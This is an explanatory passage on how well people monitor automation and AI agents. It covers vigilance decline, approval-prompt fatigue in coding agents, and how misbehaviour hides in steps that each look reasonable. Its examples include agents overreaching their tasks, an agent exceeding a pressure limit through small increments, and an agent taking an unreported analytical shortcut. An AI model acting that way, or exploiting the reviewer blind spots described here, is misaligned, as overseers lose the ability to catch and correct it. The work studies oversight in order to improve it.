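Patricia DeLucia, who co-wrote the 2019 driving study, suggested that drivers may also get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. Researchers cannot separate complacency from the effect of time if everyone watches the same automation for 40 minutes. They have to change how the automation behaves and keep the length of the watch the same.

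In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers kept a simulated aircraft on course and managed its fuel while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any fault the system missed. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers caught about 33% of the missed faults when the reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they did well whether or not the system's reliability varied.

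Complacency in this study was largely a matter of how people divided their attention. When the automation behaved predictably and people had other jobs to do, they looked at the gauges less. That is often a sensible use of time, but it leaves to chance whether they notice when the automation fails.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic case, with a single failure in a half-hour session. Volunteers doing several tasks at once were more likely to miss the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The vigilance decrement and complacency probably both contributed.

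Complacency is a failure to check. Like daydreaming, it can look in the data like both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although it is neither. An operator who has not looked at the second gauge has no evidence to judge, so telling them to raise the alarm more readily would not help. The remedy has to make them look at the gauge or bring its reading to their attention.

The US Federal Aviation Administration expected to find complacency in air traffic control but largely didn't. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours and look for pairs at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs, but it missed 2 of the 24, one early in the session and one near the end. Students with the aid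 detected those two pairs 87.5% of the time and students without it 90%, a difference of one detection out of 40.

The aid slowed the students down at first. They took an average of 28 seconds to notice the first pair that the aid missed, while the other group took 14 seconds. By the end of the session, the two groups were about equally slow.

Thackray and Touchstone thought the students stayed attentive because the instructions had told them that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching these was an important part of their job. The students also had only one display to watch, like the volunteers in Parasuraman's second experiment, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. With 20 students in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Thackray and Touchstone warned against applying the result to systems that fail very rarely.

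Their results do show a vigilance decrement, though. Every student noticed the early pair, and all the misses came in the last half hour. The detection rate for the late pair was 75% with the aid and 80% without it. In the other kind of event, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and no student in either group missed this at any point in the two hours. The students could see the Xs at a glance, but they had to keep comparing numbers to find a matching pair. An owner who wants people to catch a problem late in a shift should try to make it visible at a glance.

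### Why rare misbehaviour is easy to dismiss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when the evidence is in front of them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Wolfe and colleagues concluded in 2007 that rarity had changed the volunteers' criterion, not their sensitivity. A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun suggests the same. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of displays with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as the targets became more common, which is what a looser criterion produces.

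A strict criterion makes sense for someone who just wants to be right as often as possible. In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on the base rate, p, and on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of a miss:

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

For an operator with a d′ of 2.5, as in the earlier comparison of two operators, this gives:

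| Base rate of misbehaviour | Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best criterion, c | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 0 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 1.8 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 2.8 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 150 times as high | 0.8 | 69% |

If one action in a thousand is misbehaviour, an operator who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will let 93% of it through. This happens even if the operator has good eyesight and training, because they treat a needless check as being as bad as a burst main. Many workplaces teach people to do this by complaining about every false alarm.

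Changing the criterion is harder than the formula suggests. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of persuading volunteers to adopt a better, looser one, and most failed. The method that worked was a short burst of practice in which targets were common and the volunteers learned after each image whether they had been right. They kept the looser criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

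### Do skilled operators do better?

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. A control-room operator knows the plant, has other things to do and may lose their job if they miss something serious. Some researchers have argued that the declines in performance seen in laboratories shrink or disappear in work like this.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes some evidence for that view. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which might produce a signal. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people who had practised until the task was automatic performed steadily. But complexity doesn't always prevent a decline. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, detection began to fall from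 the first signal.

Sharpe and colleagues accept that experienced operators can partly compensate by using their knowledge of procedures and the situation. They still think human attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise, though they call this an open question. They cite evidence that nuclear operators disengage from monitoring over time and fail to notice when a system is in the wrong mode.

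Researchers disagree most sharply over whether more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Wickens, Onnasch and others proposed that the more a task is automated, the better people do while the automation works and the worse they do when it fails. They based this "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, on 18 studies, few of which involved professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and they handled failures no worse.

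In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment should have made the automation fail, not the plant. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, a computer system that guided crews through test procedures, worked throughout. The experiment therefore shows that crews with more automated help could still deal with a plant fault, but not that they would have noticed the computer recommending a wrong step.

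Wickens and colleagues also objected that each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference. They pointed out that the researchers had measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current readings. They added that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, since operators felt further out of the loop as automation increased.

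Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They had already questioned in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether the existing data could support design decisions for complex work. Their general warning about simple laboratory tasks is fair, but the valve experiment offers little reassurance that people monitoring an agent will notice when the agent itself goes wrong.

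Settling the matter would require a long study of experienced crews in which the automation itself occasionally fails. Thackray and Touchstone called for field studies of that kind in 1989. Without one, the owner of a critical system shouldn't assume that their own operators will decline by a laboratory figure such as 10% or 21%, or that experience will prevent the decline. It is safer to expect operators to miss some failures even at the start of a shift and more of the subtle failures later, and then to measure how many the station's own operators miss.

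### Breaks, rotation and other remedies

There is good experimental evidence that breaks help. Mackworth found that half an hour away from the task, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in performance over time. In 1958, Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Telling people how they were doing helped in Mackworth's experiments too, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

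No comparable figure exists for shift length. Sharpe and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed limit on how long a person should monitor continuously. Since most of the loss comes in the first half hour, breaks within a twelve-hour shift would probably help an owner more than cutting the shift to eight hours, although operators have other reasons to want shorter night shifts.

Rotation, in which people take turns at the screen, could provide those breaks, but its effect on detection is also unmeasured here, and Sharpe and colleagues list it among the measures that still need testing. In a control room, Bainbridge's manual operators needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the plant, so a new operator on a 30-minute turn might spend all of it catching up. Two operators who stay in the same room and take turns watching would lose less of that feel. They should always know whose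 turn it is, since people who monitor as a team may each assume that someone else will catch the problem.

Active tasks can help if they are short and don't compete with the watching. Mishler and Chen asked one group of drivers eight easy questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. This group caught 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% for drivers who had no questions. A third group answered questions about the road, such as the current speed limit, and also caught 94.5%. Mishler and Chen suggest that these drivers had to look around for the answers, which cancelled out the benefit of being more alert.

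They also cite an air traffic study in which clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace removed the decrement, and a truck-driving study in which a brief voice task every 15 minutes improved driving. Continuous tasks that occupy memory tend to make the decrement worse. A pumping-station operator might therefore click to acknowledge each pump start, but shouldn't fill in a maintenance report while watching. The click could still become a reflex, like the written logs that Bainbridge distrusted. Similarly, people refuse approval prompts less often as a session goes on, as the next section describes.

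Varying the reliability of the automation had the largest measured effect, raising detection from about 33% to 82% in the 1993 experiment. The owner of a waterworks can make failures more frequent from the operator's point of view, without making the agent less reliable, by inserting seeded faults, which are harmless misbehaviours added on purpose. The owner can then tell the operator which ones they missed. This would give a complacent operator a reason to keep checking, and would resemble the practice with feedback that helped Wolfe's volunteers. The owner could also have the operator run the pumps by hand for part of each shift, which would replace some of the passive watching and slow the loss of skill from disuse.

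## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

With approval prompts, the operator doesn't have to keep watch, because the agent can't act until a person presses "allow". At the pumping station, the agent couldn't bypass the interlock on pump 2 while the operator was looking at another screen. The operator also has time to prevent the harm, since it can't start until they have answered.

Approval prompts are a common safeguard for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. In the manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, the agent stops for approval before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

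Approving actions one at a time doesn't protect against an agent's failure to act. If the agent fails to start a pump, for example, it doesn't propose anything, so the operator gets no prompt. Like a delay, a prompt can also hold up a command that would make the plant safer, such as slowing the pumps when the pressure is too high.

For everything else, safety depends on whether the person refuses the right actions. Aviation researchers were studying this 25 years ago as "management by consent". In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation proposed an inappropriate way of carrying it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead,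 especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing problems in how the automation would carry out the instruction.

### What 1,053 testers let through

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. To find out how often users approve dangerous commands, someone has to insert some deliberately and count the approvals.

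Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and examined how they answered approval prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the vendor was interested in their answers to these prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

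Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, which uses a second AI model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
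| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The programmer Willison noted that the check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only about 5% of those.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become worse at recognising danger, or just readier to press "allow". These explanations are hard to separate because Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless prompts. A small increase in readiness to approve could explain the drop. For example, if testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early on and 0.5% later, their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, measured by d′, would be about 0.9 both times. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked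 fastest, unless Anthropic chose at random when each person saw the dangerous command.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files or an operator responsible for a town's water. That probably made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in a post announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for many users.

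The post reports that Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Operators of another critical system might catch more or less than 13.6%, but an owner who relies on approval prompts as the main safeguard needs some evidence that their operators would do much better.

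### How well could the testers tell danger from routine?

To get a rough estimate of the testers' sensitivity, we can replace the missing false alarm rate with the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code users refuse in their own work:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

The response criterion, c, is about 1.5, which would make these reviewers very reluctant to refuse an action. They would also be much worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones than the two invented operators in the first section, who had a d′ of 2.5.

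This estimate is rough, because the two rates come from different people doing different work. Many refusals also reflect preference rather than a false alarm about safety, as when a developer refuses a harmless command because they would rather solve the problem another way. If only a third of the refusals were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be 1% and d′ would rise to about 1.2.

In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, and had to allow or refuse each of its 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9%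 of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

Some of the approvals were probably not failures of detection. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for that call, but few people would object to it, so participants may have noticed that it went beyond the task and approved it anyway.

### Why a browser game is a poor guide

Players of a browser game also did better than Anthropic's testers. The game, described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a post on the developer's blog scalex.dev, gave players 60 seconds to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. Over about 40,000 plays and more than 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats.

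Players caught the other threats partly because they were suspicious of commands in general. They blocked a harmless change to a software download setting 59% of the time and a routine clean-up of temporary files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

| | Share of prompts that were dangerous or overreaching | Prompts per session | Dangerous or overreaching actions refused | Acceptable actions refused |
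|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | Over 50 in some sessions | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan's participants | 39% | 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev's players | About 34% | About 10 | About two thirds | 43–59% for three commonly blocked commands |

About one command in three in the game was a threat, whereas a developer may work for weeks without seeing one. Frequent threats probably made players more willing to call a command a threat, just as frequent targets made Wolfe's volunteers more willing to report a target. The game also froze for a couple of seconds after each mistake, so players learned at once when they were wrong.

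The players had also chosen to play a game about spotting dangerous commands, and some players came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, so they were probably more interested in security than most people who answer prompts at work. Anyone could play more than once and learn the commands. The time limit would have made players do worse, but nobody knows by how much.

The game is more useful for comparing kinds of command, because they all appeared under the same conditions. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of commands that went outside the project, for example to read stored passwords. They did worst on "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project's settings list as "analyze". In the game, this script sent data to an outside server. Nearly 65% of players approved the command, although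 the script was visible in the history just above the prompt.

An operator might similarly refuse "shut down all pumps" at once but approve "run morning routine" without looking at what the routine now contains.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer a long series of prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem developers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource. In its hypothetical example, a reviewer who gets five requests a day reads each one carefully, while a reviewer who gets 500 is tired by the three-hundredth and approving out of habit.

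Developers describe something similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

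About 77% of people in the survey said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that people may be less selective than they think. However, the testers and the survey respondents were different people.

Many users go further and switch the prompts off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The Decoder reported that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises as they gain experience.

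*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to decide.

The same could happen in a control room. An operator tired of prompts might tick "always allow pump commands" during a busy night shift, and the rule might still apply months later. The manager would believe that a person approves every command, and the agent's log would look normal. The owner of a critical system, rather than whoever is on shift, should therefore decide which actions can skip approval.

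Reducing the number of prompts should help, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In another part of Yan's study, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to a person. The 44 people in this group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 seconds for those who had to approve all 18 actions. They still refused only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% in the other group. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict the argument about 500. But it suggests that having more time for each decision doesn't necessarily lead people to make better ones.

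### What the prompt should say

The wording of approval prompts may matter as much as their number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a bare command on a single line. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?"

Even a full command may not contain what the user needs to know. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* points out that an agent that can edit files without approval could put harmful code in one and then ask to run it under a harmless name. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A prompt can supply only some of that information.

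At the pumping station, a poor prompt might read "Write 1 to register 40112. Allow?" A better one would read "Bypass the low-inlet interlock on pump 2. Inlet flow is below the safe minimum. No maintenance crew is signed in." An operator could answer the second without being an expert on the control software. The flow reading and crew status should come directly from the plant's instruments and sign-in records, because an agent that is wrong about the pump's state will also describe it wrongly.

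A refusal also needs a clear scope. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An operator who refuses the bypass on pump 2 probably doesn't want the agent to ask for the same bypass on pump 3 a minute later.

### Asking about plans instead of actions

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual actions. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, which users can compare with what they wanted, and it needs approval once per task instead of every few seconds.

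Many rejections of plans are probably requests for a different design, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure what share of dangerous plans users detect, or what share of plans are dangerous. There is no detection rate for plans to compare with the 13.6%, because nobody has inserted clearly dangerous plans and counted how many people refuse them, as Anthropic did with commands.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In the study, 48 participants supervised agents that operated live websites, using four strategies that differed in how much the person delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve participants' ability to correct such actions, once visible, to the same extent. Whether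 participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was needed.

Approving a plan therefore seems to help mainly by preventing problems. At the pumping station, the agent might propose to refill the tank overnight with pumps 1 and 2, keep the pressure at 6 bar and leave all interlocks on. The operator could spot a bad idea in that plan before midnight. But if the agent then decides at two o'clock to bypass an interlock, having approved the plan doesn't help the operator notice. The software should stop the agent and ask the operator again before any departure from the plan.

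People can also set rules in advance. A third group in Yan's study, with 35 people, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was at work. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came up, while the people who reviewed every action individually approved 40%. Even counting the actions that their "never" rules blocked, this group stopped only about 40% of the overreach.

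Yan cautions that the rules determined which prompts people saw, so the approval rates are not a fair test of the prompts themselves. The study also doesn't establish whether people feel safer once they have set a rule. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the prompt appears, so an action that the agent must never take needs a hard limit instead.

### When a prompt is worth the attention

Each prompt takes the operator's attention away from other work, including later prompts. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that the operator refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and that each prompt takes 8 seconds, as in Yan's study. The operator would have to answer about 7,400 prompts for every dangerous action they stopped, which would take roughly 16 hours.

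Now suppose the agent asks only when it wants to bypass an interlock, one in 20 of these requests is wrong, and the operator refuses 60% of the wrong ones. Even if the operator spends two minutes checking each request, stopping one wrong bypass takes about 33 requests and a little over an hour. These numbers are invented, but the difference is so large that moderate changes to them wouldn't reverse the result.

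For the pumping station, the owner might decide as follows:

| The agent wants to | Ask first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change a pump's speed within its normal range | No | The agent does this all day, and an automatic pressure limit would catch more |
| Bypass an interlock | Yes, if the owner can't make it impossible | The request is rare, the damage can be permanent, and the operator can check whether a crew is on site |
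| Raise the setpoint above 6.5 bar | Yes, but ask an engineer | The request is rare, the rule is clear, and nothing bad happens while the agent waits |
| Slow a pump because the pressure is too high | No | Waiting for an answer could burst the main |

In the second and third rows, a prompt can still fail, but the person has a reason to take it seriously and a way to find the answer. Anthropic similarly recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its testers caught so few dangerous commands. In March it also wrote that the automated check could be a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. Few people can do that hundreds of times a day, but an operator who gets two interlock requests a week has time to phone the maintenance crew before answering.

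## Spotting misbehaviour when every step looks reasonable

Some misbehaviour consists of locally reasonable actions, which look acceptable by themselves but are wrong given the state of the plant, the agent's earlier actions or a rule about the total. A reviewer can therefore judge each step sensibly and still fail to prevent the harm.

### Five small increases

Suppose the pumping station also feeds a hillside estate through a smaller main, where engineers have set the pressure at 4 bar. The agent may raise this pressure by up to 5% at a time when residents complain of weak showers. Because the estate's pipe joints are old, the total rise must stay within 25%, for a maximum of 5 bar. Over a fortnight, the agent makes five increases.

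| Increase | Pressure before | Pressure after | Size of this step | Total rise from 4 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 bar | 4.20 bar | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.20 bar | 4.41 bar | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.41 bar | 4.63 bar | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 4.63 bar | 4.86 bar | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 4.86 bar | 5.11 bar | 5% | 28% |

Five increases of 5% raise the pressure by about 28%, because each applies to a pressure that already includes the earlier ones (1.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.28). Even a reviewer who remembers all five may add them up, get 25%, and conclude that the agent stopped exactly at the limit.

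Reading the fifth request more closely wouldn't help if it reads "Raise hillside pressure by 5%", because it contains neither the starting pressure nor the limit. If it reads "5.11 bar, limit 5.00 bar", a reviewer can see the problem without remembering earlier requests or doing any arithmetic. An alarm that sounds only when pressure changes by 10% from the day before has a similar weakness, because it will stay silent however many days in a row the agent adds 5%.

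Sometimes the reviewer needs to know how the agent got its answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the lab's tolerance. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

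The lab's lead researcher also described an error that can be hard to notice. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label ends up one frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. The researcher does a quick visual check that the traces of a fly's left and right legs alternate, but they may still alternate after a shift of one frame.

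An agent at the pumping station could similarly report the reading from a single gauge as the whole town's average pressure. The figure might be accurate for months, until a pipe broke on the other side of town.

### Why one odd step proves little

A reviewer who can't find a clear violation may look for steps that seem slightly off, such as a command the agent repeats for no obvious reason. But agents that are behaving properly also do odd things.

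Suppose that the agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000. In those runs, 1% of its steps look odd, while in sound runs 0.5% do. A reviewer picks a step at random and it looks odd. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

odds after = odds before × (0.01/0.005) = (1/999) × 2 ≈ 1/500

The reviewer's estimate of the chance that the agent is misbehaving should rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. Stopping the agent on this evidence would be a mistake about 499 times out of 500. Letting it continue is reasonable, but a reviewer who decides this way at every unusual step will never stop the agent.

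Reviewing more of the record helps, but less than one might expect, because steps that look normal count as evidence that the agent behaved properly. The table assumes that the steps are independent and that the reviewer finds odd steps at the rate typical of a misbehaving run.

| Steps reviewed | Odd steps found | Chance that the agent is misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.7% |
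| 4,000 | 40 | About 70% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% |

After 1,000 steps the reviewer still has little reason to intervene, and few people would read 4,000. In practice odd steps probably come in clusters, so even a record of 4,000 steps would be less conclusive than the table suggests.

Better evidence helps a reviewer more than a longer record does. If a pressure above its limit, with no approval on file, appeared in half of all misbehaving runs but in only one of every 10,000 sound runs, seeing it once would raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance of misbehaviour from 1 in 1,000 to about 83%. These rates are invented, but an event that sound agents almost never cause will always be more informative than one they cause half as often as misbehaving agents do.

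### Thirty-six programmers and a hidden defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded where people go wrong when an agent's work looks acceptable. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent produced correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and code that passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

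In one task, the agent had to calculate each member's balance from their charges and refunds. Its code ignored the refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

One participant did nothing in their last task, which left 71 tasks with a hidden defect. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of them got:

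| Stage | Tasks | Where the others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a hidden defect | 71 | |
| The participant did some extra checking | 65 | In 6, they relied on the supplied checks |
| The checking was relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | In 23, it stayed general; in 2, they fixed the defect by another route |
| It produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | In 5, they tested a different risk |
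| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | In 5, they had the evidence but misread it |
| The participant resolved the defect | 28, including the 2 by another route | In 4, they recognised the defect but did not fix it |

Participants resolved 39% of the defects, although they did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks. Over half of the 43 failures ended in general checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own solution. The main problem was that reviewers didn't know which test would give a different result if the work were wrong, so telling them to check more carefully would not fix it. For the hillside main, an engineer could work out what the pressure would be if the agent had changed nothing this month and compare it with the current reading.

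Participants rarely knew when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a supervisor will learn almost nothing by asking people whether they are sure.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen participants resolved one hidden defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they resolved.

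Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true in a control room, the owner should choose a reviewer who understands pumps over one who has used many agents.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Requiring a minimum review time might still achieve little, because some of the extra minutes presumably went on repairing the defect after finding it, and the tasks that took longest were not the ones where people did best. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a timetable task and resolved 8% of its defects, compared with 6.1 minutes and 75% for the refund task.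 Because results varied so widely between tasks, the 39% detection rate can't be applied to other work.

Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but none of these measures reliably separated the people who caught a defect from those who missed it. In computer use, the clearest difference was that people who caught a defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

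After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the next three, they resolved 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They did extra checking about as often as before, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks instead of 31%. One participant said that the results made them suspect a trap. Because the study measured resolved defects but not false alarms, it can't show whether participants had become better at telling good code from bad or just more suspicious. Practice may also have helped.

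A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an operator who has just dealt with one of the agent's mistakes will check its next task closely, but a single success may end the extra scrutiny.

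### A reasonable process with a wrong result

The programmers could run the agent's code to see what it did. When an agent has searched websites or adjusted a plant overnight, the reviewer usually has to judge the result from a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how a trace's design affects this judgement. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

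In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 attempts that finished, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

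The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots as evidence. The third listed the assumptions behind the agent's answer and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants had to decide whether each result was correct, and could open the full trace.

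| Summary | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on correct results | Average time on wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People who accepted a wrong result often justified this by saying the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this mistake, because a box labelled "find child's price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. The list of assumptions shows the reviewer that the agent guessed.

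The difference between 39% and 65% may not be due to the list alone. Each summary came with its own three tasks, and the tasks with the list may have been easier. Participants also spent longest on wrong results when they had the list, and they opened the full trace more often with it than with the other summaries. Some found the list confusing because it separated the result from the order of events.

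For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants used both this and the original interface, with tasks balanced between the two. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct results with the new one.

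With the new interface, participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds, down from 271. But those who missed one were more confident in their wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but the greater confidence is a serious drawback if it stops reviewers from asking for help.
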